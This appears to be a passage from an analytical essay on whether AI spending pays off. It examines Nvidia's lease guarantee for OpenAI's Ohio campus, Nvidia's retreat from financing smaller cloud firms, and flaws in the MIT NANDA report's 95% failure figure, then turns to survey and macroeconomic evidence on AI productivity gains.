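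Nvidia then reduced the guarantee to less than $120 billion because investors worried about its exposure, according to The Next Web's *Nvidia halved its $250bn promise to OpenAI*. Fortune (2026) reported that the companies signed on August 17, with a limit of $105 billion. Bloomberg's *Nvidia Will Back First Phase of OpenAI Project* (2026) described this as an agreement to "spend" up to that amount, but Nvidia will pay under the guarantee only if OpenAI gets into trouble.

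Dina (2026), in *Nvidia's $105bn Ohio guarantee covers buildings, not OpenAI*, compares Nvidia's guarantee to a car lease in which someone promises that the car will still be worth a set amount at the end. Nvidia pays only if OpenAI defaults on a lease or becomes insolvent. Before Nvidia pays, SB Energy must try to find another tenant at the same rent and, if that fails, try to sell the site. Nvidia then covers the shortfall, up to the guarantee's limit. If Nvidia had guaranteed that a building would be worth $10 billion and SB Energy could sell it for only $6 billion, Nvidia would owe $4 billion. OpenAI has agreed to repay whatever Nvidia pays out.

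Dina's title overstates the separation between the buildings and OpenAI. *Securing the Infrastructure of Intelligence*, Nvidia's defense of the deal, states that the company's support covers "defined portions of lease and power payments" as well as the value of the site. The guarantee takes effect in phases as the data centers open between 2028 and 2030, and Nvidia's exposure falls as OpenAI pays its rent.

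In return, Nvidia will be the only supplier of AI computing equipment at the campus. The guarantee applies to the first 4.25 gigawatts. Nvidia expects each generation of its systems there to bring in $150–200 billion of revenue, and OpenAI could replace the chips several times during its 20-year lease. That makes the guarantee look like a good trade for Nvidia, as long as OpenAI can afford the chips.

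Nvidia also denies that this is circular financing, saying, "No. OpenAI will pay the lease." But OpenAI (2026) says it will pay from its revenue and cash flow and from "capital raised from investors", and Nvidia is one of those investors. Nvidia is also investing $1.5 billion in SB Energy, joining SoftBank and OpenAI as an investor (NVIDIA, 2026). So Nvidia has a stake in both the landlord, SB Energy, and the tenant, OpenAI, and an exclusive right to sell OpenAI its equipment. Nvidia is not lending OpenAI the money for chips, the way Lucent lent to Winstar, but OpenAI can't use the chips without the buildings.

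The bigger problem is that OpenAI would be most likely to default, leaving Nvidia to pay, if demand for AI had collapsed or the industry had built too many data centers. SB Energy would then struggle to find another tenant, and the site would sell for much less. OpenAI's promise to repay Nvidia would be worth little if OpenAI were insolvent. At the pace of its latest quarter, Nvidia could cover the full $105 billion with about five months of profit, but its profits would probably be falling too.

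None of this would matter much if OpenAI failed for its own reasons and customers moved to its rivals. Nvidia says it could find another tenant among cloud companies, AI labs and other businesses. That is plausible in the conditions of autumn 2026, when Microsoft could not meet demand, but the guarantee lasts 20 years and has to hold up in worse conditions too.

### Nvidia's retreat

Nvidia was also backing many smaller companies. In *‘I don’t even need you guys’*, an account of Wall Street Journal reporting, Dina (2026) writes that Nvidia took part in 129 venture deals in a year, up from 49 in 2023, and that these 129 deals made up 27% of the value of all venture deals worldwide. Nvidia's filings listed $36 billion of guarantees for cloud companies. Many of these companies are neoclouds, smaller firms like CoreWeave that specialize in renting out AI chips.

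Nvidia announced a financing program in July, and about a month later Huang and Kress were questioning whether some of the deals were worth it. By the end of August, Nvidia had paused several that were in progress. The Datatech Times' *Nvidia pauses AI cloud financing deals over antitrust fears* (2026) attributes the pause to antitrust concerns, so worries about returns may not have been the only cause.

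One detail in Dina's account supports the critics. Huang told his finance team that the big cloud providers planned to use other companies' chips, which left Nvidia committed to buying more silicon wafers and memory than it needed. A company with excess inventory has a strong reason to help weaker customers buy its products, as the telecom equipment makers did. By October, though, Huang told neocloud executives in Berlin that he didn't need them, because Elon Musk wanted all the capacity. Either demand had recovered or he was bargaining. He also told them to make their own customers pay upfront.

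Kress became interim chief executive when Huang left on November 12. Reuters' *Nvidia CFO Colette Kress Named Interim CEO After Challenging Huang* (2026) reported that she had challenged some of his bets, and startups expected her to cut back further. On November 17 she told analysts that Nvidia was taking "a very strong look" at which companies it would help to finance. She denied that this was a policy change, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia spells out when its data-center loan guarantees apply* (2026). She also said the Ohio guarantee would apply only once OpenAI's financing, land, power and purchases of computing equipment were under way.

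Huang may resume the deals now that he is back, but the retreat began while he was in charge, so his return doesn't necessarily end it.

If Nvidia does finance fewer customers, its sales will test Burry's claim better than any evidence available in 2025. Sales to neoclouds and other smaller buyers should fall sharply if those buyers depended on Nvidia's money, and hold up if they have paying customers of their own. These purchases nearly tripled in the year to Nvidia's latest quarter, but Nvidia was still financing many of the buyers for most of that time, so the increase doesn't settle whether they depended on its money.

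## The MIT report and the evidence on returns

Even customers who pay for AI with their own money will stop if it earns or saves them too little. In her August 2025 column, Morrow used one statistic to suggest that such low returns were already typical. She wrote that MIT researchers had shown that 95% of companies' generative AI programs failed at their main purpose, "ginning up more revenue".

The number comes from *The GenAI Divide* (Challapally, Pease and colleagues, 2025), a report produced with NANDA, an MIT project that designs ways for AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision) to work together. The report doesn't support Morrow's sentence and only partly supports its own headline.

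### What the researchers did

Between January and June 2025, Challapally and colleagues interviewed representatives of 52 organizations, surveyed 153 senior leaders at four industry conferences, and reviewed more than 300 publicly announced AI projects. Estrada's *MIT report* (2025), the Fortune story that made the 95% figure famous, instead gives 150 interviews and a survey of 350 employees. Kahn (2025) repeated those counts three days later in *An MIT report that 95% of AI pilots fail spooked investors*. Campus Technology's *MIT Report* gives the correct numbers, 52 and 153. It is unclear where Fortune's numbers came from.

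The report defines success in two ways. In the main text, a custom tool succeeds if users or executives say it has had a "marked and sustained" effect on productivity or on profit and loss. In the appendix, a tool succeeds if the company keeps using it after the pilot (a limited trial before regular adoption) and can measure its performance. A tool that sorts customer complaints slightly faster could meet the appendix's definition but not the main text's.

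Neither definition requires more revenue. The idea that they do probably comes from Estrada, who wrote that about 5% of pilots "achieve rapid revenue acceleration". Many companies buy AI to cut costs instead, and some of the largest gains in the report were savings. A few companies saved $2–10 million a year by ending outsourcing contracts for customer service and document processing.

Challapally and colleagues say they measured returns six months after each pilot. They finished their research in June 2025, so those pilots must have ended by about December 2024, and the results reflect AI tools from 2024 or earlier. Large companies also needed nine months or longer to get from a pilot to full use. The researchers acknowledge that six months may be too short for complex systems and may understate their success.

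### 95% of what?

The MIT report applies its 95% figure to organizations, pilots and custom tools. Its summary opens with the claim that "95% of organizations are getting zero return". Two sentences later it says that 5% of AI pilots are producing millions of dollars in value, and further on that 5% of custom tools reach regular use. These percentages would match only by coincidence. For example, a company that runs ten pilots and adopts one tool is a successful organization, even though 90% of its pilots failed.

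The only data that could support the figure are in a chart of how far organizations got in adopting AI. Out of every 100, 60 had investigated custom AI tools, 20 had piloted one and 5 had successfully implemented one. For general chatbots such as ChatGPT, the numbers were 80, 50 and 40. The failure rate therefore depends heavily on which organizations we count.

| Organizations counted | No success with a custom tool | No success with a chatbot |
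|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 95% | 60% |
| Those that investigated one | 92% (55 of 60) | 50% (40 of 80) |
| Those that piloted one | 75% (15 of 20) | 20% (10 of 50) |

The 95% includes 80 organizations that never piloted a custom tool, and 40 of those had never looked into one. Wiblin (2026), who hosts a podcast for the careers organization 80,000 Hours, made this his main objection. He noted that a quarter of the organizations that ran a pilot succeeded, which he found impressive given how much a tool had to achieve.

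But Wiblin's figure is uncertain too. If the percentages come from the 52 interviews, as he suspects, only about ten organizations ran pilots and two or three of them succeeded. Three successes out of ten are compatible with a true success rate of about 7% to 65%. The figure is also a share of organizations, so the success rate of individual pilots could be lower. The interviewers asked how many pilots each organization had launched and how many were now in use at scale. The answers would have settled this, but they weren't published.

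The opening paragraph of the report also treats "zero return" and "no measurable P&L impact" as the same thing. If a tool saves 200 employees two hours a week each, and their time costs $50 an hour, the saved time is worth $1 million over a 50-week year. Profit may not change at all if the employees spend that time checking their work more carefully. If they use it to sell more, the gain at a company with $500 million in revenue is about 0.2%, which ordinary changes in sales would hide. One procurement executive told the researchers that he or she had no way to quantify the benefit of a tool that helped a team work faster.

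A company that can't measure any gain from AI doesn't know its return. The return may be zero, but the lack of a measurement doesn't show that it is.

### Chatbots, and tools bought or built

Workers at more than 90% of the companies regularly used personal AI tools for their jobs, while only 40% of the companies had bought an official subscription. One corporate lawyer still drafted in ChatGPT even though her organization had spent $50,000 on a tool for analyzing contracts.

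The report's text gives the 90% as a share of companies, but its chart labels it as a share of employees, as does the written summary of Wiblin's episode. Elsewhere the report says both that almost everyone used a language model for work in some form and that just over 40% of knowledge workers use AI tools personally.

Challapally and colleagues give this use little weight because they think it raises individual productivity but not profit. Wiblin replies that a company with more productive staff should be able to sell more or hire fewer people. This is true if managers know about the time saved. When employees use chatbots without telling anyone, managers can't reorganize the work around the chatbots, and the employees probably keep much of the benefit.

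The report's advice to buy tools rather than build them has weak support. According to the report, tools from outside partners reached regular use about 67% of the time, and tools that companies built themselves about 33%. Any mixture of those two rates gives an overall rate of at least 33%, which is hard to reconcile with the 25% in the chart. A table in the report labels the same numbers as percentages "of deployments", so they may instead be each method's share of the successful projects. Estrada also wrote, incorrectly, that internal builds succeeded "only one-third as often" as purchases, which would mean 22%. The report warns that companies that buy tools may differ from those that build them in ways that affect the result.

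### The critics and the market

Kevin Werbach, a professor at Wharton, read the report several times and could not work out where the 95% figure came from. In a 2025 post, *MIT Report on Generative AI Deployments Criticized for Lack of Evidence*, he called on NANDA to release its data or retract the report. He had requested a copy through NANDA's online form but received nothing, and eventually found it in someone else's post.

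In *Why We Don't Believe MIT NANDA's Weird AI Study*, Raynovich (2025) also complained of unlabeled and confusing charts. He cited more than 130 case studies in which companies reported gains from AI. As he admits, his collection favors successes, so it can't show how common they are.

Wiblin's other complaint is about the authors' interests, as all four worked on AI agents. They blame failed projects on tools that don't learn or remember, and recommend agent systems, including NANDA's own, as the solution. The report has no conflict-of-interest statement, although the acknowledgments describe what NANDA builds. The only named reviewer, Pradyumna Chari, is also one of the authors. Kahn saw no indication that NANDA had skewed the results. Authors who stand to benefit from a conclusion can still be right, but readers have more reason to want their data.

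The authors do not seem to have answered these criticisms publicly. The lead author, Aditya Challapally, discussed the findings with Estrada, but before the criticism appeared. In December 2025, MIT's press office described the report as unpublished work that had not been peer-reviewed.

Fortune published Estrada's story on August 18, 2025, and shares in Nvidia, CoreWeave, Microsoft and Alphabet fell that week. Kahn wrote that they supposedly fell because of the report and Altman's remarks about a bubble. He noted that investors had ignored similar results before, such as the consulting firm Capgemini's 2023 finding that 88% of AI pilots never reached regular use. He concluded that investors were looking for an excuse to sell. This seems right, since few of them could have read the report.

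The critics showed that the 95% figure is unreliable, but not that most corporate AI projects pay off. Werbach said there were good reasons to doubt that they do.

### What companies report now

Better surveys have also found small returns so far. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), a National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) working paper, reports surveys of executives at nearly 6,000 companies in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. Central banks helped to run most of the surveys, and the samples came from broad panels of companies rather than conference audiences. The surveys found that 69% of companies used AI, but 89% of executives reported no effect on productivity, measured as sales per employee, over the previous three years. More than 90% reported no effect on employment.

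How well the 89% supports Morrow's case also depends on which companies it counts. If it includes the 31% that don't use AI, then about 16% of the companies that do use it have seen an effect. Executives also expected a larger effect over the next three years, with an average productivity gain of 1.4%, or 2.25% in the United States, though news coverage of AI may have influenced their forecasts.

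For *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 750 American finance executives over about the same months. On average, the executives thought AI had raised their companies' labor productivity by 1.8% in 2025. When the researchers calculated the gain from the changes in revenue and employment that the executives attributed to AI, they got only about 0.8% in finance and other high-skill services, and about 0.4% in manufacturing, construction and low-skill services.

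Baslandze and colleagues think the difference probably reflects a delay, because better products and faster work take time to bring in revenue. The executives may also have overestimated the benefits of something they had chosen to buy.

Small gains can still be worth paying for if the tools are cheap. The median company in this survey had revenue of $46 million and planned to spend $35,000 on AI in 2026. A 0.4% gain would add about $184,000 to that company's revenue. If a fifth of that were profit, it would roughly cover the cost. Most businesses are therefore risking little on AI, unlike the companies building data centers for them.

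The effects on individual tasks are much larger. According to a review of experiments in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, AI usually raises productivity by 20–60% in controlled studies and by 15–30% in real workplaces. Whole companies can still see only tiny gains when people use AI for a small part of their work. The executives in Yotzov and colleagues' survey used it for an average of 1.5 hours a week. If AI makes a person 25% more productive during those hours, it saves about 22 minutes, or 0.9% of a 40-hour week.

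Other results depend on how researchers define a return. The Algorithmic Bridge contrasts the MIT figure with an October 2025 Wharton report, in which about 75% of enterprises already had a positive return on generative AI. A tool that earns slightly more than it costs has a positive return, but few people would call its effect "marked and sustained", so both reports could be right about the same company.

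Company accounts should be more reliable than opinions, but they are hard to interpret. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) compares large American companies and finds that those with deeper AI adoption don't consistently have higher revenue per employee. AI may not have helped much yet. It is also possible that, outside the technology sector, companies with less productive staff are keener to adopt AI, which would hide any benefit in this comparison.

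Employees' use of AI also remains ahead of their employers' formal adoption of it. *Is generative AI really changing public sector work?* (Esnaashari, Sippy and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 3,362 public sector workers in Britain, the United States, South Africa and the European Union. In the EU, 65% used AI but only 19% said their organization had formally adopted it. Across the survey, 79% of users said AI had made them more productive. Public agencies mostly don't sell anything, so even a large improvement in their work would not produce the kind of return Morrow described.

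### The AI companies' own returns

Spending on AI is a cost to the customer and revenue to the seller, so either can do well while the other does badly. Challapally and colleagues put total business investment in generative AI at $30–40 billion. By the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic alone was earning revenue at a rate of $68 billion a year. Spending would probably not have grown this fast if nearly all customers were getting nothing from it, though some may be experimenting or afraid of falling behind.

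Anthropic's own return is still small. Its operating profit in the second quarter and its loss in the third add up to a profit of $407 million on revenue of roughly $29 billion, or about 1.4 cents per dollar of sales. Without the third quarter's charitable charge, it would be about 8 cents. Morrow's claim that the company had no demonstrable path to profitability was reasonable in August 2025. Anthropic has since made an operating profit, but it hasn't shown that it can do so consistently while paying for the computing power it has promised to buy.

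The case for OpenAI is weaker. Kahn reported in August 2025 that OpenAI had just reached $1 billion in monthly revenue for the first time, and that figure grew by about two-thirds by the end of the year. But OpenAI still needs investors' money to meet its commitments to suppliers, so revenue growth alone might not save its plans if investors lost confidence.

### The whole economy

Building data centers adds to GDP whether or not they later make money. The economist Jason Furman estimated in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026) that construction had so far raised US GDP by about 0.3%. The effect is small for such a large boom because most of the money is spent on imports. If a company spends $10 billion on a data center and $7 billion of it goes to imported equipment, the project directly adds only $3 billion to American output.

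Furman's estimate rises to about 0.6% when he includes the stock market boom, presumably because people spend more when their shares are worth more. That part could disappear if share prices kept falling. He called the evidence of productivity gains from AI "debatable and not large".

Official figures are consistent with this. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November 2026, in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, that output per hour had grown 2.1% in a year, at the low end of the range for the previous two years. Anthropic's revenue grew about twelvefold over the same period, so one might expect productivity growth to have sped up somewhat if its customers were gaining a lot.

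But the gains could be real and still too small to notice. If all of Anthropic's customers were American and got twice as much value from its models as they paid, their net gain would be $68 billion a year, about 0.2% of US GDP. Productivity growth often changes by more than that from one quarter to the next for other reasons.

Such a delay also has a precedent. The economist Robert Solow observed in the 1980s that computers were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics, and productivity growth accelerated in the following decade. Baslandze and colleagues see a similar pattern in AI. The comparison makes later gains plausible but doesn't show how large they will be, and a technology that never raised productivity much would look the same at this stage.

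Forecasts of AI's effect on productivity differ enormously. Yotzov and colleagues cite an estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu that AI will raise US productivity by at most 0.66% over ten years. They also cite one by Briggs and Kodnani that generative AI could add 1.5 percentage points to productivity growth every year for a decade, or about 16% in total. Most of the gap comes from different assumptions about how many tasks AI can do and how much it saves on each. A little of it arises because Acemoglu's figure is for total factor productivity, which measures output relative to both labor and capital, while the other is for output per worker. AI models have improved greatly since both forecasts, which makes Acemoglu's upper limit look too low.

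Even a large gain for the economy might not appear as profit for the companies that use AI. If every law firm could draft contracts in half the time, competition would push down the price of a contract. Revenue per lawyer might hardly change, and most of the benefit would go to clients.
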